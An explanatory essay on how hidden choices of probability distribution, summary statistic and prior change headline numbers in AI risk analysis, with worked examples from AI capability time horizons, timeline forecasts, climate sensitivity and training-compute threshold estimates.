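# Hidden distributional assumptions behind headline numbers in AI risk analysis

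## How a range becomes a single number

AI risk analysts try to estimate how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve, how often they fail and how much harm they could do. Few of these quantities can be measured directly, so analysts usually start from a range. Most readers see only the headline number, the single figure by which people report and remember an analysis. To reduce the range to that number, analysts make several choices about probability. Readers seldom see these choices, and a different but equally defensible choice may give a very different number.

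Four kinds of headline number are common. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some laws impose duties when it exceeds a threshold. Capability timelines predict the date by which AI will be able to do some job. Pass rates are the share of test tasks on which a system succeeds or behaves safely. Catastrophe probabilities estimate the chance of a disaster, up to human extinction. The evidence for these numbers ranges from thousands of recorded test runs to gut feeling, but the steps from evidence to figure are much the same.

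### Four honest answers from one range

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a quantity, such as the cost of an accident in millions of dollars, lies between 10 and 1,000. By convention, the analyst splits the remaining 10% evenly, with a 5% chance that the true value is below 10 and a 5% chance that it is above 1,000. This makes 10 the 5% quantile, meaning the value below which 5% of the probability lies, and 1,000 the 95% quantile.

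Forecasters often state their views as quantiles. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January forecast of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Cotra's forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 had a 20% quantile of about 15 hours, a 50% quantile of 24 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40 hours.

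Two quantiles do not specify a distribution, which assigns probability to every value the quantity might take. The analyst with the 10-to-1,000 range has not said whether 50 is more likely than 500, so someone has to choose the distribution's shape. For quantities that could span several powers of ten, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Errors are then multiplicative, so a median estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

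An analyst who has chosen a lognormal distribution can summarize it with one of three standard numbers: the median, the mean or the mode. The median has half the probability on each side. The mean is the probability-weighted average. The mode is the value where the curve peaks. A quicker method is to average the two ends of the range without using a distribution.

| Figure | Value | Chance that the quantity is higher, under the lognormal |
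|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | 505 | 12% |
| Mean | about 266 | 24% |
| Median | 100 | 50% |
| Mode | about 14 | 92% |

All four are valid summaries of the same stated range, yet the largest is about 36 times the smallest. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution instead, the midpoint is the mean, median and mode, but there is also a nearly 5% chance that the accident has a negative cost.

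The mean is somewhat suspect here because much of it depends on the curve's shape in a region the analyst said little about. It is well above the median because of the upper tail, the extreme high values far from the distribution's centre. Values above 1,000 contribute about two-fifths of the 266, but the analyst said only that they had a 5% chance. The mode depends on the scale, and its peak moves from 14 to 100 when the same distribution is plotted in powers of ten.

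Gaps between mean and median can be much larger than this. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. They drew a value for each factor at random from its published estimates, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting distribution had a median of 100 civilisations and a mean of 53 million.

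### The steps in between

The chain begins with a stated range or with data. A stated range often serves as a prior, the distribution an analyst assumes for a quantity before using the data at hand. Using it this way assumes that people who say they are "90% sure" are right nine times in ten. Data come with assumptions too, usually in the methods section. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, measures how long tasks take humans by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. It leaves out failed attempts and averages the successful times with a geometric mean, which averages logarithms. An arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% longer, according to METR (2026) in a January note on the limits of its method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons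 by 28–47%.

The next step is to fit a distribution or a curve. For the 10-to-1,000 range, that distribution is the lognormal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the equivalent step for test results. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This number doesn't show how much success rates vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

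Fitting involves so many small decisions that analysts lose track of them, and readers of the results are unlikely to notice them either. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* compared 1,253 statistical models that different researchers had built to test one hypothesis on the same data. Many of the choices were so small that the researchers did not register them as decisions, but together they were far from trivial. Greater expertise in methods did not bring the results closer together.

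The fitted quantity then goes into a larger model, where analysts may be tempted to replace the whole distribution with a single value, called a point estimate. Suppose a safety fund can cover accident costs up to 500. The fund is adequate if the model uses the median of 100 or the mean of 266, but not if it uses the midpoint of 505. Using the whole lognormal gives about a one-in-eight chance that the fund runs out, which is the only one of these answers that would be much use to someone running the fund.

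Sandberg and colleagues point out that a point estimate amounts to a claim of complete certainty about the value. They illustrate the problem with a toy calculation of the probability that a galaxy has no intelligent life. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 inhabited ones, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. Drawing the factors at random instead produces an empty galaxy more than 21% of the time. The expected number of inhabited stars is 100 with either method, but the point estimates understate the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

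Often several people have answered the same question, and someone has to pool their answers. If the first analyst's median is 100 and a second analyst gives a median of 1,000, with a 90% range of 100 to 10,000, the arithmetic average of the two medians is 550 and the geometric mean is 316. A report may give "the experts' average" without specifying which one it is. Some pooling is less formal. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) cites Barack Obama's account of the meeting about whether Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound. Some intelligence officers put the chance at 30 or 40% and others at 80 or 90%, and Obama told them it was "basically 50–50".

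The analyst then picks one statistic to report, and readers may never learn which. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost the US government, predicted that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, notes that the office called its estimates uncertain and placed them in the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes, but did not quantify the uncertainty. "The middle" could refer to the mean, median or mode.

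Confusion over this step has already affected news coverage of AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The year in the title was the group's mode. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared its output, which came from median inputs, with the old mode. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had "rolled back" the timeline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares like with like, showing that Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028, as of April 2025, to December 2030, as of January 2026. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but part of the delay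 they reported came from switching statistics. The group, which has since updated its forecasts, concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. Even within one model, "the median forecast" can mean either the result of a single run with every input at its median or the median of many simulated runs, and the group notes that these can give significantly different dates.

Finally, other people repeat the figure without its range. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, many people overstate the precision of such numbers, and it is unknown whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Newer models have made the problem worse. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues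 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Dropping the range is normal practice outside AI too. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts from data journalists, survey organisations and statistical agencies. Of the 449 that presented data from which readers would draw inferences, only 14 showed any uncertainty. Hullman also asked chart makers why they had left it out. Of the 85 who answered, 53 did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 40 had no information about the uncertainty, 22 did not know how to calculate it and 15 did not want the data to seem questionable. Hullman recruited them on Twitter, so the proportions are rough. Manski reports a blunter reason from the econometrician Jerry Hausman, which is that clients need a point estimate and nobody can give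 them a bound.

Analysts may be wrong to fear that publishing a range will lose their audience. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of a 2020 study by van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter reports that a numerical range makes people less confident in the number, as it should, but doesn't make them trust the source less.

### Sampling error, personal uncertainty and disagreement

"Between 10 and 1,000" can describe three quite different situations, and the words alone do not reveal which.

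A range may describe sampling error, the variation that comes from having observed only some of the cases. Analysts usually express this as a confidence interval, a range computed from data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is a confidence interval. METR repeatedly drew random subsets of its tasks, recalculated the time horizon each time, and recorded how much it varied. More tasks would narrow the interval.

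The range may instead express one person's uncertainty, as it does for the analyst with the accident costs, in which case it isn't based on repetitions. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), tells communicators to write that experts are "90% certain" of something, so that readers take the figure for a judgement and not a frequency. It advises against the word "confidence" because of its technical meaning in "confidence interval".

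The third possibility is that the range reflects disagreement. Ten experts might each be fairly sure of a value, with the lowest at 10 and the highest at 1,000. The spread then measures how far apart they are, not how sure each one is. The spread in published probabilities of an AI catastrophe is mostly of this kind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A single probability is already a complete distribution for a yes-or-no event, so a headline quoting one person's probability omits other people's estimates but no range of that person's own. Obama's "50–50" likewise left out the officers' separate estimates,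 making their sharp disagreement sound like one person's even doubt.

### Values and structures

Most published ranges concern parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, such as exponential growth. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is a parameter, close to one half, and knowing that the coin started heads up raises it to about 51%. But if the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, and small adjustments to the one-half estimate can't account for that.

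In the accident example, the ends of the range set the parameters, and the lognormal is the structure. Doubling the upper end to 2,000 raises the median from 100 to 141. Keeping the original range but replacing the lognormal with a normal distribution raises the median to 505.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's existing results, and all four matched equally well. Under exponential growth, AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. Under one version of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so neither includes uncertainty about which curve is right. Some modellers address this by making the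 curve's shape a parameter. The AI Futures Project's model has one that sets how superexponential the growth is. According to METR's January note, changing this parameter can move the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to settle its value.

Many choices matter less than this one. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives mostly give results inside its very wide confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. The estimated speed of progress also changed little in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A systematic error in the human task times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger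 professionals, which could change the doubling time as well.

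## Choosing a probability distribution for a stated range

An analyst who chooses a family of distributions for a stated range makes a structural assumption long before fitting any growth curve. The family determines whatever the range doesn't specify, including how likely the extreme values are.

### Fitting a lognormal

Take a 90% range from *a* to *b*. Because 90% of any normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, the distance from ln *a* to ln *b* under a lognormal is 3.29 standard deviations. This gives the lognormal's two parameters:

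- log-mean: μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2
- log-standard-deviation: σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29

For the accident costs of 10 to 1,000, μ is 4.61 and σ is 1.40. As given earlier, the median is e^μ = √(ab) = 100, the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 266 and the mode is e^(μ − σ²) ≈ 14.

The mean grows exponentially with σ², so it is very sensitive to the width of the range. If an analyst widens the range to between 1 and 10,000, the median stays at 100 but the mean rises to about 5,000. An analyst who widens the range to acknowledge uncertainty therefore also makes the expected loss from an accident 19 times as large.

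The same method works for other pairs of quantiles. With the 20% and 80% quantiles, the divisor is 1.68 instead of 3.29. A median and one upper quantile are also enough, and Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a help page for a modelling program, gives a formula for the median and the 95% quantile. An analyst with a best guess as well as a range can check whether a lognormal fits both. Vivarium's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for simulation modellers, suggests considering a lognormal when the reported value is close to √(ab). Cotra's time-horizon forecast passes this check, since √(15 × 40) is 24.5 hours and the stated median was 24.

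The lognormal is a reasonable first choice for a quantity that is the product of many independent positive factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, so such products tend towards a lognormal. But analysts often use the lognormal simply because a quantity can't be negative.

### What forecasting software does with a range

Many analysts never write these formulas because their software applies them. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing "5 to 10" produces a lognormal with its 5% and 95% quantiles at those values, according to *Squiggle Overview* (2020) by QURI, which develops the language, and an older Squiggle function reference. A commenter on *What is estimational programming*, a post about the language, read the documentation as saying that Squiggle switches to a normal distribution when the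 two ends have different signs. If so, changing a range from "1 to 1,000" to "−1 to 1,000" raises the median from 32 to about 500.

Guesstimate, a spreadsheet-like tool, offers three shapes for a range. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the normal and lognormal options treat the range as a 90% interval, but the uniform option, which makes every value equally likely, treats the ends as hard limits. So a user who switches from lognormal to uniform changes the shape and also, perhaps without noticing, goes from 90% sure to 100% sure. (Guesstimate handles proportions separately, turning "1 of 5" into a beta distribution, a shape that analysts also use as a prior for pass rates.)

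The triangular distribution is popular because it needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, which people can readily supply. Interviewees usually can't provide the shape parameters that a beta distribution needs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Appendix X*. GoldSim's *Triangular Distribution* explains that users of the simulation program can choose to make the logarithm of the variable triangular instead. With inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000, the median is 333 for the ordinary triangular distribution and 100 for the logarithmic version.

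### Tails

The table compares five distributions that all put 5% of the probability below 10 and 5% above 1,000. In the last row, the logarithm of the quantity follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal.

| Shape | Median | Mean | Chance above 500 | Chance above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 505 | 505 | 50.5% | 0 |
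| Log-uniform | 100 | 251 | 18.5% | 0 |
| Log-triangular | 100 | 238 | 13.6% | 0 |
| Lognormal | 100 | 266 | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| Log-Student t | 100 | infinite | 9.9% | 0.9% |

The uniform distribution fits poorly because it has to start at −45 to put 5% of its probability below 10. The other four have the same median, and the last three have roughly similar implications for someone running the safety fund that covers costs up to 500. For an insurer worried about costs above 10,000, the probability is about one in 2,000 under the lognormal and about one in 110 under the Student t, and the stated range gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

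The mean in the Student t row is infinite because the probability falls too slowly to offset the exponential growth in cost. An analyst can make the mean finite by capping the cost, perhaps at the total wealth of the world, but then the cap largely determines the mean.

Asking an expert for more quantiles narrows the choice of distribution less than one might hope. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2008) imagined an expert who states a median and two quartiles. A normal distribution, a Student t and a Cauchy distribution (a Student t with 1 degree of freedom and very heavy tails) all matched the three values exactly. Gosling then added the 10% and 90% quantiles but allowed for slight imprecision, so that a stated 90% quantile might really be the expert's 87.5% quantile. Few people can judge probabilities more precisely than that. Practically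 any symmetric, single-peaked distribution still fitted. Gosling suspects that the tails often make little difference, but they can matter a lot when there are no data or the data are surprising.

In forecasts of AI capabilities, the probability of extreme outcomes can also depend on which distribution is fitted to the stated range. A lognormal fitted to Cotra's 20% and 80% quantiles gives a 1% chance that the time horizon exceeds 95 hours. If the logarithm of the time horizon instead follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, fitted to the same quantiles, the 1% threshold is 238 hours.

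### Why no scale is neutral

An analyst with no idea where in the range the value lies may want a prior that favours no part of it. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one. This works for the faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity the analyst has to decide which possibilities count as equal, and that depends on how they describe the quantity.

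In 1889 Joseph Bertrand published what became the standard example. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If "at random" means picking two points on the circumference, the answer is one in three. Picking the chord's midpoint at random along a radius gives one in two, and picking the midpoint anywhere inside the circle gives one in four. The answers differ because each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities.

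Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, give a version closer to ordinary forecasting. Suppose someone measures an unknown X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a uniform prior on X, the chance that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on X⁴, the chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event, is 7.8%. Someone who held both beliefs would pay 0.97 for a ticket worth 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a ticket worth 1 if X⁴ is above 81. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they would spend 1.04 to receive 1.

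A uniform prior is a definite opinion. Annan notes in a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), that someone with a uniform prior on X believes X is ten times as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 2.5 and 3.5.

Analysts can also adopt such a prior without realising it, by treating a measurement and its error as a distribution for the true value. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) illustrates this with the timing of a stone dropped from a colleague's head height. The stopwatch reads 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25. Treating these figures as a distribution for the true fall time gives a 16% chance that the colleague is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres (the paper has 4.5, apparently a slip). The measurement is fine but adds almost no information about a man's height,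 so an analyst who started with the known distribution of heights would end with nearly the same one.

### Doubling times and Jensen's inequality

Suppose an analyst believes that some AI capability doubles every 3 to 7 months and wants to know how much it will grow in two years. At the midpoint of the range, 5 months, it would double 4.8 times, which is 28-fold growth.

Another analyst describes the same range as a rate. Doubling every 7 months is about 1.7 doublings a year, and doubling every 3 months is 4 a year. The midpoint is about 2.86 a year, which gives 5.7 doublings over two years, or about 53-fold growth. Both analysts calculated correctly, but they described the range differently.

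Averaging over the whole range changes the answer again. If the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between the two ends, the mean growth is about 77-fold. The fastest cases raise the mean because doubling every 3 months gives 256-fold growth, while doubling every 7 months gives only 11-fold.

| Assumption about the 3-to-7-month range | Median growth | Mean growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time uniform between the ends | 28-fold | about 52-fold |
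| Rate uniform between the ends | about 53-fold | about 77-fold |
| Doubling time lognormal, with a 90% range of 3 to 7 | about 38-fold | infinite |

Jensen's inequality explains the gap between 53 and 77. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average output is at least as large as the output at the average input. Growth is a convex function of the number of doublings, so mean growth is higher than growth at the mean rate. The rate is also a convex function of the doubling time, so averaging the two end rates gives a faster pace than averaging the two end times. Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether to spread probability evenly over times or over rates.

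The lognormal has the advantage that if a doubling time is lognormal, so is the growth rate, and their medians correspond exactly, so the two analysts would agree on 38-fold. Their mean growth would be infinite, though, because the lognormal gives some probability to arbitrarily short doubling times, and growth increases without limit as the doubling time approaches zero. The lognormal's tail is fairly thin, but it is still too heavy to give a finite mean when the quantity feeds into an exponential.

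Multiplying the means of independent quantities gives the correct mean of their product, whatever their distributions. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post about estimating the cost of a car trip, multiplied fuel cost per mile by distance, first with whole distributions and then with their means, and got an expected cost of $49.18 both times. Jensen's inequality matters for division, because 1/x is convex. For a lognormal, the mean of 1/x is e^(σ²) times the reciprocal of the mean of x. That factor is about 1.07 for a 90% range of 3 to 7, which hardly matters, but about 7 for a range of 10 to 1,000.

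### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists argued for years about a very similar choice in estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming in degrees Celsius from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Researchers often estimate it with Bayes' theorem, multiplying a prior distribution by the likelihood to obtain an updated distribution called the posterior. The likelihood is how probable the observations would be at each value of the sensitivity.

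Some observations more directly constrain the feedback parameter, which measures how much extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is roughly 3.7 divided by feedback, so the two are inversely related, as doubling time and rate are. A feedback estimate with normally distributed errors never entirely rules out zero feedback, where sensitivity is infinite. The likelihood therefore levels off at high sensitivities instead of falling to zero, and under a uniform prior on sensitivity, these high values keep adding probability up to whatever limit the researcher sets.

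Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that estimates of climate sensitivity depended critically on the investigators' prior assumptions. They proposed to remove this arbitrariness by choosing the prior to suit the forecast's purpose, making it uniform over the quantity being forecast. For forecasts of warming this century, they obtained a range of 1.4 to 4.1°C. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the upper end of their 5–95% range was 11.6°C. Frame and colleagues' 2014 *Correction* fixed errors in the likelihood and raised that figure to 14.5°C. They maintained that the main finding, the importance of prior assumptions, still stood.

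The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted the uniform prior in its 2007 report, according to Lewis (2014), *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, a guest post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science. In the comments, Lewis says that one study's 95% bound rose from about 3.5°C to 14.2°C when the 2007 report replaced the study's effectively uniform prior on feedback with a uniform prior on sensitivity.

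Annan and Hargreaves objected that nobody believed such a prior. A uniform distribution from 0 to 20°C puts a 70% probability on sensitivity above 6°C before anyone looks at the data, and cutting it off at 10°C still leaves 40%. The cut-off also affects the result, and no one had given a good reason for choosing a particular value. Journals repeatedly rejected their manuscripts before one accepted essentially the same argument, as Annan announced in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009). It was published in 2011.

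Their 2020 paper applies three priors to the same record of historical warming to isolate the prior's effect. The 95% bound was 6.3°C with a uniform prior on sensitivity, 3.1°C with a uniform prior on feedback, and 5.0°C with half of a Cauchy distribution, which has a long upper tail. The medians were closer together, at 2.1, 1.5 and 2.0°C. A reader who wants a central estimate could use any of the three, but the upper tail is what matters for catastrophe, and the 95% bound roughly doubled when the uniform prior was on sensitivity instead of feedback.

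Lewis prefers a Jeffreys prior, which depends on how informative the data are at each value. Unlike a uniform prior, it gives consistent answers on every scale. On Frame and colleagues' data, its results were close to those of a method that uses no prior, while the uniform prior made the 95% bound nearly three times as high. Annan and Hargreaves reject it because it assigns zero probability to outcomes that the observations can't inform us about. That is a serious fault in an analysis of rare disasters. Someone with only a stated range also can't use a Jeffreys prior, because it has to be derived from a model of how the data arise.

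### Maximum entropy and expert priors

The best-known general defence of a default distribution is maximum entropy. Entropy is a measure of spread, and the rule is to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. *Learning from both experts and data* (2019) justifies this on the grounds that the analyst should add as little as possible to the information experts supply. If the constraints are the mean and variance of the quantity's logarithm, the rule produces a lognormal, which seems to justify the usual practice.

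But the analyst with the accident costs stated two quantiles, not a mean or a variance. The maximum-entropy rule has no solution for quantiles alone, because the outer 5% can always be spread further. If the analyst adds hard limits of 0 and 10,000, the maximum-entropy distribution has three flat steps, with 5% of the probability below 10, 90% from 10 to 1,000, and 5% above 1,000. Its median is 505 and its mean is about 730. Raising the upper limit to 100,000 increases the mean to about 2,980. If the analyst instead works with the logarithm of the cost, the median returns to 100.

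Maximum entropy doesn't solve Bertrand's problem, because the analyst still has to choose a scale and often an outer limit. Specialists know about this difficulty, and *A historical view on the maximum entropy* (2022) cites work on how to get "beyond uniform" when applying the method to an interval. The rule is useful when the constraints are what the analyst actually knows, but an analyst who has only a 90% range needs some other justification for a lognormal.

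Expert priors start from what informed people believe. Annan and Hargreaves took a distribution from a survey of climate experts, updated it with satellite data, and got a 5–95% range for climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.6°C. When they tried a prior with greatly exaggerated tails, including a 15% chance of sensitivity above 6°C, the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. To check that this prior wasn't ruling out high values, they also ran it with invented data pointing to a sensitivity of about 9°C, and the range moved to between 6.4 and 14.3°C. This is decent evidence that a reasonable prior need not determine the result when the data are informative.

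Lewis argues that expert priors tend to perpetuate the existing consensus. Another objection is that experts may already have seen the data, in which case the analysis counts it twice, although Annan and Hargreaves used a satellite analysis published more than ten years after the survey. In a *Comment*, Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010) criticised Annan and Hargreaves for assuming, in an earlier estimate, that different sources of evidence were independent. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, argued that ignorance about the climate was too deep for any single distribution and that methods which assign ranges of probability would suit it better.

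Curry's objection has more force for AI risk than it had for climate. By 2020, climate scientists combining several lines of evidence had a 95% bound of 4.7°C, and none of the alternative assumptions they tested raised it above 5.7°C. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no comparable data to correct a bad prior. When they elicit distributions from experts, the fitted shape, such as the gamma curves that AI Impacts fitted to survey answers, determines the probabilities the experts did not state. An easy precaution, which *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) recommends for parameters that could span orders of magnitude, is to run the analysis twice, once with a prior uniform in the quantity and once with a prior uniform in its logarithm, and to report any significant difference.

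## Training compute estimates and thresholds

A lognormal distribution suits training compute better than it suits most quantities in AI risk analysis, because outsiders usually estimate compute by multiplying several uncertain factors. Training compute is also one of the few of these quantities that governments have written into law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025. In the United States the usual figure is 10^26. The Biden administration used it in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California used the same figure to define a frontier model in SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025.

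These laws apply to the true amount of compute, which the developer knows. Almost everyone else has to work from estimates, including the researchers who forecast how many models a threshold will cover.

### Estimating compute from outside

One method estimates training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and the utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice). Suppose news reports suggest that a lab used 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the total is about 8 × 10^25 operations.

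The other method starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 450 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 450 billion × 30 trillion operations, which is also about 8 × 10^25. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count.)

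Leading labs seldom publish these inputs. Suppose the analyst's 90% ranges are a factor of 2 either way for the number of chips, 2 for the training time and 1.5 for utilisation. If the errors are independent, the squares of the logarithms add:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.06 ≈ ln 2.9

The combined range is therefore about a factor of 3 each way. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a widely used database of AI models, gives a 90% range of about the same size for compute estimates it labels "confident". The factor is 10 for "likely" estimates and 30 for "speculative" ones.

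### Ten models just below the line

With a factor of 3 uncertainty each way, the model estimated at 8 × 10^25 has a 90% range of 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. A database lists it below the 10^26 threshold, but under a lognormal distribution the threshold is only a third of a standard deviation above the median, so the model has about a 37% chance of exceeding it.

Suppose there are ten such models. Counting by point estimates puts none of them above the threshold, but the expected number above it is 3.7. How far the true count may be from 3.7 depends on whether the ten estimates share their errors.

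| Assumption about the ten estimates | Expected number above 10^26 | Chance that none is above |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 100% |
| Independent errors | 3.7 | 1% |
| The same error in all ten | 3.7 | 63% |
| Independent errors, and all ten also twice too high | 0.85 | 41% |

The last row is the most relevant to current estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

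Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, replied to backslashN with a list of guesses that may have been wrong. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, assuming roughly 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of data per active parameter. The revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the earlier estimate. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. The lower parameter count roughly halves it again, because it reduces both the computation per token and the number of tokens. Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which matters for hardware estimates because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

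An analyst who makes the same guess about data or number formats for every model will make the same error every time. Averaging reduces independent errors but not a shared one. The average of ten independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 3, is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.4, and with 100 estimates the factor is 1.1. But if every estimate is too high by a factor of 2, the average will be too, however many estimates there are, and the narrow interval around it will be misleading.

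Trend lines are less sensitive to bias in the estimates. If all estimates are too high by the same factor, the line shifts up, but its slope still gives the right growth rate. The slope is wrong if the bias changes over time, which may have happened when labs became more secretive. If estimates were accurate in one year and three times too high three years later, a true growth rate of 3.1-fold a year would look like 4.5-fold.

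### Forecasts of how many models will pass the thresholds

In April 2025, Epoch's data listed about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these totals will grow.

| End of year | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
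| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, allotted part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They used two estimates of the total's annual growth, 6.3-fold from past data and 3.4-fold from another forecaster's more detailed analysis. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. The weights matter a lot because, over four years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies the total by 134 and 6.3-fold by 1,575. Using a geometric mean with the same weights would change the result little, to just under 4.0-fold.

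Another input is the largest model's share of each year's training compute. Past values were spread fairly evenly between 10% and 50%. Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 5% and, for the forecast years, replaced a uniform distribution with a lognormal one because they expected more developers to train models at the largest scale. The lognormal distribution reduces the median share from 27.5% to about 16%, and they note that low shares strongly affect the counts.

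Their intervals reflect uncertainty in parameters like these. They don't account for models missing from the database, which probably make the medians too low. They also don't account for errors in the compute recorded for each model, which McCandlish's statement suggests may make the medians too high. Kumar and Manning checked the model against 2020–2023, and all 24 observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, so this is weaker support than a test on unseen data would give.

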